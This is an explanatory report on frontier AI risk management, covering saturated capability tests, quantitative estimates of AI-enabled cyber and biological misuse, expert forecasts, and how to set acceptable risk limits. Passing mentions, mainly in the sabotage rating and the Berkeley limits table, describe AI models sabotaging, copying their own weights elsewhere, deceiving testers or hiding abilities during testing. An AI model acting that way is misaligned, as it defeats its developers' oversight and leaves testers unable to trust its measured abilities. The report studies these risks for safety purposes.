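A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. Saturation is a particular problem for tests meant to rule out dangerous capabilities, because developers make them easier than the harmful activity. As long as models fail, everyone can be fairly confident that they are below the threshold. Once models pass, the test can't show whether they have reached it, because even the hardest question may be much easier than a real attack.

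Models are saturating more of the tests. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic gave the saturation of its methods as a reason to develop new ways of assessing automated research. In the summer, Astra got full marks on ExploitBench. Harder tests help for a while, but writing them takes scarce experts, and models may pass the new tests soon after the experts finish them. Anthropic also found that models take longer to assess as they approach a threshold, which is when the company most needs to know whether they have reached it.

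The decision then depends on expert judgement. Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". An expert who has spent a week with a model may understand it better than someone who sees only its test scores. But the experts are often employees or contractors of the company that wants to release the model. Anterola and colleagues also complain that companies often use private tests, so outsiders can't easily repeat the experts' work. They want common minimum thresholds that auditors could check, but they found too little evidence to set a defensible number for biology. Common wording would make companies easier to compare, but setting that number would still require more evidence.

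For automated research, Anterola and colleagues propose measuring AI progress itself, establishing a baseline trend and checking whether progress departs from it. This measure can't saturate the way a test can, but a departure from the trend takes time to show up, and AI companies hold much of the data.

Even if tests no longer settle whether a model has reached a capability threshold, they can still support a precautionary trigger, which applies once they stop showing that the model is safe. Saturation is a fairly clear sign that this has happened. Developers gave Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent stronger safeguards while still unsure, and OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra more than three weeks before it reached a firm conclusion. Waiting for proof would have left all three models less protected in the meantime. Anthropic adds that early use gave it practice, since it expected to find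 and correct faults in its new filters before it was certain to need them.

The reply works best the first time a company crosses a given threshold. Once the company has its strongest available safeguards in place, another inconclusive result changes nothing unless there is a higher threshold with stricter requirements, and the tests for that threshold have to be good enough to rule out that the model has reached it. The trigger also can't show whether the safeguards are sufficient, because the company would need to know roughly how likely the harm is, and "we cannot rule it out" is compatible with any probability from one in a million to near certainty.

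## Estimating risk in numbers before a release

To know how much harm to expect from releasing a model, a developer that can't rule out a dangerous ability has to estimate how likely the harm is and how large it would be. Capability thresholds can't provide these estimates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) points out that a company that measures only abilities can't know how much its safeguards reduce the risk, or show that they reduce it enough.

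Ordinary risk management separates estimating a risk from deciding whether it is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) calls these stages analysis and evaluation. In analysis, an organisation works out the likelihood and consequences of a harm. The paper notes that there is little stable scientific consensus about advanced AI because the technology changes so fast. The methods for estimating its risks are therefore still experimental.

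### Words, bands and numbers

Developers can use words, bands or numbers to express a risk estimate, such as the chance that their model contributes to a major cyberattack in the coming year.

| Form | Example | What a decision-maker can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Qualitative | "Low" | Sort risks roughly and weigh the reasons given, even with very little data |
| Semi-quantitative | "Between 0.1% and 1%", chosen from a fixed list of bands | Rank risks against each other and set a rule for each band |
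| Quantitative | "About 0.4%, and probably between 0.05% and 2%" | Add risks together, compare a safeguard's benefit with its cost, and check the result against a numerical limit |

Verbal risk ratings suit cases where the evidence consists mostly of arguments. For example, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its models in 2025 as very low but not fully negligible. But one reader could take that to mean one in a thousand and another one in a million, and they might never notice that they disagreed. Readers also cannot add up five "low" risks.

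Each band usually covers a factor of about ten, so a company can often choose a band when it couldn't defend a single number. But the rating doesn't show changes within a band. In the table's example, a rise from 0.2% to 0.9% leaves the rating unchanged, while a rise from 0.9% to 1.1% moves it up a band.

When a risk limit is a number, engineers can calculate whether a design meets it. In aviation, US guidance calls for failures that would prevent a safe landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours (about 114,155 years of continuous flying by one aircraft), according to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). Numerical predictions are also much easier to prove wrong than a prediction that damages will rise "significantly". If a company predicts that AI will raise yearly damages tenfold and they don't change, it knows that it has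 to review its reasoning.

### The basic formula for misuse

For deliberate misuse, the usual calculation multiplies four quantities:

*expected yearly harm = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × harm per success*

Expected harm is the average harm over many imagined years, some much worse than others. Marginal risk is the expected harm with the model minus the expected harm without it.

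The table applies the formula to the extortion of mid-sized firms. All the figures are invented.

| | Without the model | With the model | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 200 | 260 | 1.3 |
| Attempts per group each year | 5 | 8 | 1.6 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 4% | 5% | 1.25 |
| Harm per success | $2 million | $2 million | 1.0 |
| **Expected yearly harm** | **$80 million** | **$208 million** | **2.6** |

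The model adds $128 million a year. If safeguards such as filters and account bans remove three quarters of the addition, $32 million remains.

Each of the three increases is modest, but together they more than double the harm. An uplift study would normally measure only the change in the chance of success. Raising that from 4% to 5% adds $20 million if nothing else changes. Most of the added harm comes from more groups making more attempts, which a test of individual skill can't measure.

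In practice, nobody would know the multipliers this exactly. Suppose the number of groups could rise by a factor of 1.0 to 1.6, attempts per group by 1.0 to 2.5, and the chance of success by 1.0 to 2.0. At the low end, the model adds no harm. At the high end, expected harm rises by a factor of 1.6 × 2.5 × 2.0 = 8 to $640 million, of which the model adds $560 million. With the same safeguards, the added harm ranges from zero to $140 million.

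The highest figure requires all three multipliers to be at their maximum. To see how likely that is, analysts use a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each input, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. If all values in each range are equally likely and the three multipliers vary independently, the average addition before safeguards is about $193 million, and it exceeds $400 million in about 3% of the draws.

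Anterola and colleagues use a similar formula and multiply the harm by an exposure factor that depends on the type of release. The factor is 1 for a model that anyone can use online, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher for downloadable weights. They chose these values themselves, for illustration.

### Six steps from a scenario to a number

Murray, Barrett and colleagues, mostly at the research group SaferAI, describe a fuller, six-step version of this calculation. Their companion report applies it to cyberattacks.

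1. **Choose scenarios.** A scenario combines a type of attacker, a target and a method. Existing lists would give about 560 combinations, so the researchers kept nine, favouring attacks that have been common and in which AI could plausibly help. These range from amateurs who alter invoices to a leading state that steals missile designs.

2. **Break each scenario into parts.** The parts are the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance of completing each stage, and the damage. The stages come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do, such as getting into a network and moving between its computers. Smaller parts are easier to estimate and reveal bottlenecks. But if experts imagine a different route at each stage, the combined answer may not describe any real attack.

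3. **Estimate the baseline without AI.** For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, the researchers multiplied 10 groups by 200 attempts, a 6.4% chance of success and $0.8 million in damage. This gives about $102 million a year. As a check, they worked out what the gangs would earn and found it plausible, at about $210,000 per member before costs.

4. **Choose evidence about the AI model.** The researchers used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking contests, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty.

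5. **Ask experts to link test results to the attack.** A typical question is: if this is the hardest task a model can reliably solve, how likely is a gang with full access to that model to get into a firm's network? Experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. They answer separately, discuss their reasons, then answer again.

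6. **Run the simulation.** A computer turns each expert's answers into a spread of likely values and draws from it many times. It takes all the inputs for a draw from the same expert, so that one person's optimism about one stage isn't mixed with another's pessimism about the next.

The fifth step is the most demanding. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The ransomware scenario alone had ten inputs and five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to consider 50 combinations in each round, which took weeks or months. The human experts therefore covered only that scenario. For the other scenarios, the researchers had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five security specialists.

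The fourth step has the weakest evidence because neither benchmark tests whether a model can deceive an employee or negotiate a ransom. The experts had to guess those abilities from the model's performance on technical puzzles.

### What the cyber study found

With the best models of late 2025, expected harm was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest increase was in phishing by amateurs, because AI could already write personalised messages and gather information about victims. The estimates were higher still for a model that could reliably do every task in the Cybench and BountyBench benchmarks. At the time, the best models solved about 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench.

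The number of attackers contributed most to the increase in some scenarios, and the chance of success or the damage per attack did in others. This supports including all four quantities in the formula, since a company that measured only one would miss much of the effect in some scenarios.

Estimated harm fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large firms. The simulated experts' answers described the AI tools of the time as able to mislead or hinder skilled attackers. Their ranges were also narrower than the baseline's, which cut off some of the very high values that pull up an average, so part of the fall may come from the estimation method.

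The ransomware scenario shows how uncertain the totals are. With late-2025 models, the simulated experts' answers gave a most likely value of about $103 million a year, with a 5% chance that the true figure was below $9 million and a 5% chance that it was above $1.7 billion. The human experts expected much larger increases over the baseline than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The two groups largely agreed about the chance of completing each stage, but differed on the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage.

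All these figures are based on the assumptions that attackers have full use of the model's abilities, with no effective safeguards, and that defenders don't improve. Both assumptions push the estimates up. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures, and suggest using the estimates to compare risks and decide which defences to work on first. That is sensible, although most of the comparisons between scenarios also depend on simulated experts.

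### Starting from the AI system

Murray and colleagues begin with known kinds of attack, so their scenarios are skewed towards dangers that have already happened. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method used in nuclear power and aviation that can begin with the system itself. Assessors look for hazards in what a system can do, what it knows and what it has access to. They then trace how a hazard could lead to harm, working both forwards from causes and backwards from outcomes. They follow a workbook, in which they record their reasoning and uncertainty.

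The result is semi-quantitative. Assessors place the likelihood and severity of each harm in broad bands, using this formula for likelihood:

*chance of the harmful scenario = chance that the ability exists × chance that someone misuses it, if it exists × chance of harm, if someone misuses it*

The first term is useful when tests are inconclusive. A company that can't rule out a dangerous ability has to say whether it thinks the chance is 1% or 60%. Suppose it puts the three chances at 30%, 10% and 5%. Multiplying them gives 0.15%, which falls in a band from 0.1% to 1%. But if each chance could be three times higher or lower, the result could be anywhere from about 0.006% to 4%, which covers parts of four bands. Bands avoid a misleadingly exact answer, but an assessor who reports only one can still hide most of the uncertainty.

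This approach is better at finding new dangers, including those with no human attacker. But Murray and colleagues point out that it can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. A developer could use bands to survey many hazards and reserve resource-intensive simulation for the few that look most serious.

### What experts expect about epidemics

Deliberate biological attacks have been too rare for a developer to take a baseline from past cases, as it can for ransomware. To get a baseline from forecasts instead, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong records in forecasting tournaments (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*). Participants estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated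 the same chance under thirteen scenarios about what AI could do, and under others in which governments and companies had added protections.

| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test about fixing failed experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with protections | 0.4% |

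If an epidemic killed 100,000 people, a 0.3% annual chance of one would mean 300 expected deaths a year, and a 1.5% chance would mean 1,500. Since the epidemic could be larger, the increase would be at least 1,200 expected deaths a year if these figures are right.

The protections remove almost 90% of the increase in the influenza scenario. They include keeping model weights private, making safeguards harder to bypass, and requiring companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders. An AI developer can't impose the screening requirement, so it can't attribute the whole reduction to its own safeguards.

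A developer could also overestimate the contribution of one AI ability by treating the whole difference between 0.3% and 1.5% as its effect. Participants had to imagine that an AI model reached a certain score by early 2026, and they may have reasoned that such a world would have faster AI progress in general, and therefore other dangers too.

In 2025, before Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, GovAI ran a similar pilot survey on computer worms, programs that spread from machine to machine without help. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* asked cybersecurity experts and forecasters what would happen if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to write elite-level attack code. In that scenario, the median estimate of the chance of a worm attack costing at least $10 billion in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected yearly damages rose two- to fivefold, to tens of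 billions of dollars.

### Reasons to doubt the numbers

Very rare events provide almost no feedback on risk estimates. If the true yearly chance of an epidemic is 1.5%, the chance of ten years without one is 86%. If the yearly chance is 0.3%, the chance of ten years without one is 97%. It would take about 200 years without an epidemic to reject the 1.5% figure at the usual 5% significance level, and the technology will have changed long before then.

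An average also doesn't show how bad the worst case could be, because frequent small losses and a rare disaster can have the same expected harm. Murray and colleagues say their method probably underestimates risk when rare extremes cause much of the harm, and they recommend modelling those extremes separately. The average also doesn't give the chance that damage exceeds some amount, which a decision-maker may want to know.

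Another difficulty is that the inputs can depend on each other. The cyber study accounted for dependence between the stages of an attack, but not between the number of attackers and their chance of success, even though more people will probably try an attack that works more often. In the extortion example, the chance of an addition above $400 million is about 3% if the three multipliers are independent and about 19% if they rise and fall together. Poor testing has a similar effect, because if a model hides an ability or the testers fail to bring it out, every input based on the test results will be too low at once.

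Experts disagree so much that the way a company combines their answers can determine the result. Suppose five experts put a risk at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 5%. The median is 0.3%, but the average is about 1.3%. The average accounts for the possibility that the most worried expert is right, but one extreme answer can dominate it, which the median prevents. The epidemic study reported medians, while the cyber simulation gave each expert equal weight and so kept the extreme answers. Comparing their estimates without adjustment would be misleading.

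Precise figures can make an estimate seem better founded than it is. The $102 million ransomware baseline depends partly on an average ransom of $550,000. The researchers got this average by scaling up a survey figure of $106,000, assuming that a few huge payments raise the average about fivefold. The adjustment is reasonable, and another firm's data gave a similar figure, but a reader who sees only the total wouldn't know it had been made.

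A wide range can still be useful. If the whole range is above or below the company's limit, the decision doesn't depend on the exact figure. The range also shows what to study next. In the extortion example, with the other inputs at their best guesses, changing the attempts per group moves the addition between $50 million and $245 million, while changing the number of groups moves it only between $80 million and $176 million. Better evidence about attempts per group would therefore help more.

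The most serious objection is that the company making the estimate usually wants to release the model. Suppose it chooses multipliers of 1.1, 1.2 and 1.1 in the extortion example, all within the ranges given earlier. The addition falls from $128 million to $36 million, and to $9 million after safeguards. No single choice looks dishonest, but all three favour release. A company can also leave out an awkward scenario or assume that its filters work better than they do. It can guard against this bias by fixing its method before it sees the test results and having outsiders supply some of the inputs. Publishing the inputs would also help, though a company may not want to.

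### An unstated estimate is still an estimate

A company that avoids numbers because of these problems still acts on a belief about the size of the risk. Suppose filters would cost $20 million a year and remove three quarters of the harm that a model adds. If the company leaves them out because it thinks they aren't worth the money, it is acting as if the model adds less than about $27 million of harm a year, even if it has never written that figure down.

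Unstated estimates have the same problems with rare events, disagreement and incentives as published ones, and nobody can examine them. When a company publishes its numbers, a critic can accept its estimate of how many attackers there are but dispute its estimate of how often they succeed. Murray and colleagues give this as a main reason for publishing results they don't yet consider good enough to base decisions on.

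A company can't avoid judging the size of the risk, but a formula won't necessarily judge it better than an experienced person. An estimate that breaks an attack into stages can miss routes that an expert would allow for without listing them. A company should therefore also ask its experts for an overall judgement, and investigate if it differs greatly from the calculated estimate. It should give a number no more weight than the evidence supports.

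### Checking estimates against later events

A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. Catastrophes are too rare for anyone to test this on them directly, but forecasters can also predict test scores, experimental results and common crimes, and people can check those predictions within months.

The biology forecasts have been checked this way twice and were wrong in opposite directions. Most participants in the 2025 epidemic study didn't expect AI to match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

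The other check was an eight-week laboratory trial run in mid-2025 by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. It randomly assigned 153 novices to work with the internet alone or with the internet and AI models, some of which had their biological safeguards removed. The three main tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 experts and forecasters to predict how many novices would complete all three, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

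| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist's prediction | 30% | 40% |
| Median prediction of forecasters with a strong record | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all predictions | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference was about five successful people in one group and four in the other, which is far too small to show that AI made novices worse. The trial does show that the typical participant expected much more help than those models gave. The two checks suggest that experts underestimated how soon AI would do well on written tests and overestimated how much that would help a beginner in the lab. An estimate that multiplies those two judgements could be roughly right by luck if the errors offset each other.

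People with a strong forecasting record did better than the virologists, who know the laboratory work best. The groups were small and the difference could be due to chance, but it is a reason to include skilled forecasters on a panel alongside subject experts.

The results changed forecasters' risk estimates only slightly. Before seeing the results, the median forecaster put the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. Afterwards, the median among those who answered again was 0.2%. When Parry and colleagues asked about a hypothetical future trial in which 25% of participants succeed with AI and 5% without it, the median rose to 0.7%. A fivefold gain in laboratory success only about doubled the estimated risk, presumably because an attack depends on much more than laboratory skill.

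The starting figure in this survey was 0.3%, even though AI had already matched the top virologists on the troubleshooting test. The earlier panel had said that this would raise the yearly risk to 1.5%. The two surveys had different participants and slightly different questions, so the comparison isn't a direct test. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that when an imagined event happens, people will raise their estimates as much as they said they would.

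Cyberattacks are common enough to provide more data, but the effect of one AI model is hard to detect in that data. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The $128 million in the extortion example would be about 0.03% of that total, too little to detect in global statistics. Murray and colleagues suggest watching narrower measures, such as the number of ransomware attacks per group, where their calculation predicts a large change. They also propose recording predictions before running controlled studies of attackers with and without AI.

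Even detailed loss records may not show what AI contributed. The cyber insurer Resilience reports in *AI is reshaping cyber risk* (2026) that none of its clients' losses in the first half of 2026 came from attacks specific to AI, such as tricking a company's AI model with hidden instructions. But phishing and related fraud made up 85.3% of losses, up from 17.7% in the first half of 2024. AI can make fraudulent messages more convincing, but an insurer would still record the resulting losses as ordinary fraud. That share could also have risen for other reasons, including lower losses from other kinds of attack.

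Counts of software flaws would be similarly easy to misread. Suppose organisations record 50,000 flaws in one year and 100,000 in the next because AI has made flaws easier to find, and attackers exploit 2% of them in both years. The number of exploited flaws would double from 1,000 to 2,000, but someone who looked only at the percentage might conclude that the danger hadn't grown.

Such figures would count against a prediction that attackers would quickly exploit a much larger share of new flaws. They wouldn't show whether damage rose or fell, because attackers might use one flaw against a single firm and another against thousands. If many of the flaws had existed for years, finding them could make software safer by letting software developers repair them. Attackers might also start using some of the newest flaws later, which would raise the second year's share. To test an estimate of expected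 harm, a model developer would need to know how many attacks used these flaws, how many succeeded and how much damage they did, and compare that with a reasonable guess about the same year without AI.

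## Deciding how much risk is acceptable

A risk estimate measures the size of a danger, but the developer or a regulator still has to decide whether to accept it. In the extortion example, they would have to decide whether $32 million a year in added expected harm is too much for a model with safeguards.

### Risk thresholds and risk tolerance

An organisation's **risk tolerance** is the amount of risk it is prepared to accept. Every developer has one, even if nobody at the company has discussed it, because releasing a capable model means accepting some chance of harm. A **risk threshold** is a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a company might decide that a release must not raise the yearly chance of a cyberattack causing $1 billion in damage by more than 0.1 percentage points.

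British nuclear regulators consider the risk a plant poses to a member of the public unacceptable if the chance of death is above one in 10,000 per year, and broadly acceptable if it is below one in a million, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). Between those figures, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

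A threshold should also specify which risks it covers and over what period. US regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million from each of debris, toxic gas and blast during a rocket launch. They later set a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which left the total almost unchanged. If an AI company took a limit meant for all its risks and applied it to each one separately, it would accept several times as much risk. A one-year period would suit business planning but could miss a weapons project that takes longer.

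Regulators can treat one large disaster as worse than many small accidents with the same total toll. The Dutch limit for a nuclear accident that kills 10 × *N* people is a yearly probability of 10<sup>-5</sup>/*N*<sup>2</sup>. This allows a one-in-100,000 yearly chance of ten deaths, but only a one-in-a-billion chance of 1,000 deaths. Expected deaths at the limit therefore fall from 0.0001 a year to 0.000001.

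### The argument for using both kinds of threshold

Koessler and colleagues at GovAI argue that developers should define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. Their main reasons are that risk thresholds are better founded, because they limit harm itself, and that capability thresholds are easier to check.

The table shows how a company could derive one from the other. It uses invented figures for the extortion example and assumes that safeguards remove three quarters of the added harm.

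| Share of test tasks the model solves | Harm added each year without safeguards | Harm added each year with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $10 million | $2.5 million |
| 40% | $40 million | $10 million |
| 60% | $128 million | $32 million |
| 80% | $400 million | $100 million |

If the risk threshold is $50 million a year, the company could require these safeguards once a model solves 40% of the tasks, and stronger ones once it solves 60%. Both figures leave some room for error. When a new model is ready, testers only have to measure its score.

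#### Are risk thresholds better founded?

A capability threshold for biology and one for hacking have no common unit, so a company could accept far more danger from one than from the other without noticing. Estimating expected deaths or financial losses puts both risks on the same scale. A limit on expected harm also accounts for likelihood. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues thought that companies mainly asked whether an ability could cause a disaster and paid much less attention to how likely that was. Ignoring likelihood can make a capability threshold too strict, for instance if attackers can't get access to the model.

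Some of the advantages are smaller than they look. The researchers concede that a company can compare risks in the same units by estimating them, without setting a limit. Setting the limit in advance stops a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable, but also gives it a reason to produce a low estimate. One remedy the researchers suggest is to have different assessors estimate different stages of an attack.

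A limit on total deaths also does not account for who bears the risk. Regulators can correct for this. US oil and gas facilities, for example, have to meet stricter limits on the risk to people in places such as schools, hospitals and prisons.

#### Are capability thresholds easier to check?

This was more convincing in 2024 than it is now. Developers have since put several models under stronger safeguards because they could not tell from their tests whether the models had crossed a threshold. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic's admission in April 2026 that it is "hard to be confident" whether a model passes its threshold for known biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic added that, on a literal reading of its threshold for novel weapons, many models already gave significant help.

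Even so, a risk estimate is usually harder to get right, because it starts from the same tests and adds guesses about attackers, defences and damage.

To turn a limit on harm into a threshold test score, a company has to model how ability leads to harm, which involves the same guesses that make risk estimates unreliable. If the true harms were three times those in the table, an AI model scoring just below the 40% threshold would add almost $120 million a year in harm without safeguards, more than twice the limit.

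Capability thresholds let the company deal with the uncertainty earlier, when no launch depends on the answer and outsiders have time to examine the reasoning. The uncertainty remains, and the company has to repeat the calculation as attackers and defences change. Koessler and colleagues also want developers to consider a risk estimate when they make the decision, in case the capability threshold is wrong or out of date.

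#### What would have to improve

Koessler and colleagues would give risk thresholds a more direct role if estimates became more reliable. Improving the estimates would take better methods, more practice, and data on near misses and small harms. Companies and governments would also have to combine what they know, since companies understand their models' abilities and use, while governments have intelligence about attackers and society's weak points. Regulators would need enough expertise to check a company's estimate, and perhaps to make their own.

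Risk estimates could reasonably decide a model's release once independent teams with the same evidence agree on whether the risk exceeds the threshold. Estimates for cybercrime will probably meet this standard before those for biological weapons, because cybercrime produces far more data. Until then, a company that exceeds a threshold could have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests, but the estimate alone would not decide the release.

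### The objection to NIST's first draft

NIST's first draft, published in 2024, gave risk estimates a larger role. It recommended that developers identify an unacceptable level of misuse risk, compare their estimates with it, and release a model only if the risk was within their tolerance. Schuett and colleagues objected that the estimates were too unreliable to decide whether to release a model. They wanted NIST to recommend capability thresholds as well, and to use risk thresholds mainly to set those capability thresholds. Two of them had also written the paper with Koessler, so their objection applies the same argument to NIST's draft and is not independent support for it.

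They also complained that NIST had not defined "risk threshold" or "risk tolerance" and seemed to use the terms interchangeably. This matters because a company that hasn't written down its risk tolerance can set it after seeing the risk estimate.

The corresponding objective in NIST's second draft, from January 2025, is to "mitigate misuse risk before deployments", which neither requires nor rules out comparing risk with a threshold. NIST offers its practices as examples, which developers can follow in the way they consider appropriate and proportionate to the risk. It also concedes that current science may not allow them to meet every objective fully. This flexibility makes sense while risk estimates are poor, but it gives developers little help in deciding how much risk to accept.

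### Four ways to set a limit

Schuett and colleagues told NIST that there was no established best practice for setting risk thresholds. They listed four possible methods: adapting limits from other industries, weighing harms against benefits, surveying people, and looking at the risks people already live with.

Most regulators appear to have borrowed their limits on risk from other industries. Many limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million a year. Applied to everyone on Earth, that would permit about 8,000 deaths a year, so regulators often set a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once.

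Those limits can differ by a factor of 100,000. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, British regulators accept a yearly chance of one in a million from transporting hazardous substances, while Swiss regulators accept only one in 100 billion for fixed installations and tunnels. A developer could cite regulatory precedent for either figure.

Some limits from other industries don't transfer to AI models. Aviation allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, but it isn't clear whether the equivalent of a flight hour for an AI model would be a conversation, a user or a year of release. Extending the Dutch nuclear formula to 100,000 deaths gives a yearly limit of one in ten trillion. The median expert in the 2025 epidemic survey put the existing chance of a human-caused epidemic that large at 0.3%, about 30 billion times higher. Nobody could show that a model adds less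 than one in ten trillion to that chance.

Borrowing a risk limit from another industry assumes that the industry chose its limit well and that AI brings similar benefits. US nuclear regulators could compare nuclear power with coal, but a general-purpose model has no such obvious alternative. A borrowed limit also leaves out people whom the original regulators did not have to consider. US nuclear limits cover people within 50 miles of a plant, while an AI model could contribute to harm in any country.

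**Weighing harms against benefits** requires expressing both in the same unit. Maritime regulators estimated aviation's benefit per death, measured in company revenue, and applied that ratio to shipping. If the ratio were one death for every $5 billion in revenue, an AI company with $20 billion in annual revenue would be allowed four expected deaths a year, or eight if its revenue doubled. Revenue also leaves out benefits such as basic scientific discoveries, and a total doesn't show whether some people bear the risk but gain little from the product. Ziosi and colleagues warn that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety decisions when uncertainty is high and many of the harms are hard to quantify.

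Surveying the public is the most direct way to learn what risks people would accept. It works only if respondents can give meaningful answers about tiny probabilities and if rewording the question wouldn't change the result much. Surveys can't include future generations, and a survey in one country leaves out people elsewhere whom the model could affect. A majority may also accept a risk that falls mainly on a minority.

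**Inferring a limit from risks people already accept**, such as driving, avoids asking them hypothetical questions. It assumes that people know the risk and take it willingly, but many drive because they have no other way to get to work. Drivers also get something in return for the danger, but the victim of an attack planned with an AI model may never have used one.

All four methods require someone to choose how cautious to be. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to make that choice, and better incentives, because most of the harm would fall on people outside the company. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) agree that companies shouldn't set limits alone. They point out that damage a rich country could afford to repair might be catastrophic for a poorer one.

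### The Berkeley proposals

Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed limits for eight kinds of risk, including discrimination and economic disruption, which most company policies leave out. The table paraphrases some of these limits.

| Risk | Proposed limit |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | The model is substantially more useful than the internet, scientific literature and technical manuals for planning or carrying out an attack |
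| Cyberattacks | The model can help create new or highly sophisticated attacks |
| Autonomy | The model can copy itself or its weights elsewhere, or substantially speeds up AI research |
| Deception | The model can substantially and persistently deceive its testers about its abilities or safety |
| Discrimination | Measured bias exceeds industry standards and leads to substantially unequal outcomes |
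| Economic disruption | The model could displace a substantial number of jobs without measures such as a basic income, leaving large groups in poverty |

Most of these limits describe what a model can do, so they are closer to capability thresholds than to risk thresholds. Raman and colleagues say that, ideally, regulators and developers would add likelihoods and an explicit risk tolerance, but they leave the numbers blank. The limits depend heavily on the word "substantial", which they define only as more than detectable. The limit on economic disruption also depends on whether a government introduces a basic income, which an AI developer can't control.

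They set limits at a "substantial" increase in risk so that developers act before it becomes severe, and suggest that the threshold for a model with downloadable weights might be halfway to human expert level. They also want developers to consider the upper end of the error range as well as the average. If the limit is an uplift of 10 percentage points and a study finds 6 points, with a range from -2 to 14, the average is below the limit but the upper end is above it, so they recommend a larger study. They don't want companies to be penalized for every small increase they detect, since that would discourage careful testing.

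### A common limit for all companies

Anterola and colleagues tried to put numbers on a shared limit. For cyberattacks they started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, and divided it among ten kinds of attack. They then estimated how many attempts AI would add, how often these would succeed, and the damage per success. For ransomware attacks on large firms, they assumed 5,000 extra attempts a year, a 60% chance of success and $4 million in damage each time:

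5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion

For a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the ten kinds of attack add up to $67.9 billion a year if anyone can use the model online. The total depends heavily on who has access.

| Access to the model | Added harm each year |
|---|---|
| Anyone can download the weights | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone can use it online | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone can use it online, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
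| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff only | Less than $0.01 billion |

The researchers compare these figures with $1 billion, which they took from the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53. To get below that amount, safeguards would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what they have when anyone can use the model online.

The researchers chose most of the inputs themselves and present the figures as an illustration. They left out AI's help to defenders, although about 73% of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing and other common crimes where they think defensive AI is most advanced. The 60% success rate comes from a simulated company network, where Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in six of ten attempts. Multiplying separate estimates for each stage of such an attack gives 8.4%.

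They argue that the harm from open online access would exceed $1 billion even if defenders cancelled out all the added harm from common crimes, since $18.25 billion would remain. This is correct, but the estimate could contain several errors at once. Using the 8.4% success rate as well reduces the remainder to about $2.8 billion. If global cybercrime also costs only $100 billion a year, the low end of the estimate, the remainder falls to about $550 million. This is below $1 billion, although no single one of these changes would bring it that low.

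The limit has less support than the calculation. The $1 billion in SB 53 refers to damage from a single incident, while the estimates are yearly totals for mostly small crimes. The researchers acknowledge this and use the figure only as a rough reference. They don't show that $1 billion a year is the right amount of damage for society to accept.

The researchers propose a capability test as the trigger, in keeping with the advice of Koessler and colleagues. Stronger safeguards would apply once a model can complete the whole simulated attack within a fixed computing budget. Mythos Preview did so in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two, while no model tested before them did. To prevent one lucky success from deciding the result, the researchers require the lower end of a statistical error range to be above zero. But they chose the Clopper-Pearson interval, whose lower end is above zero after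 any success, so one success would still be enough.

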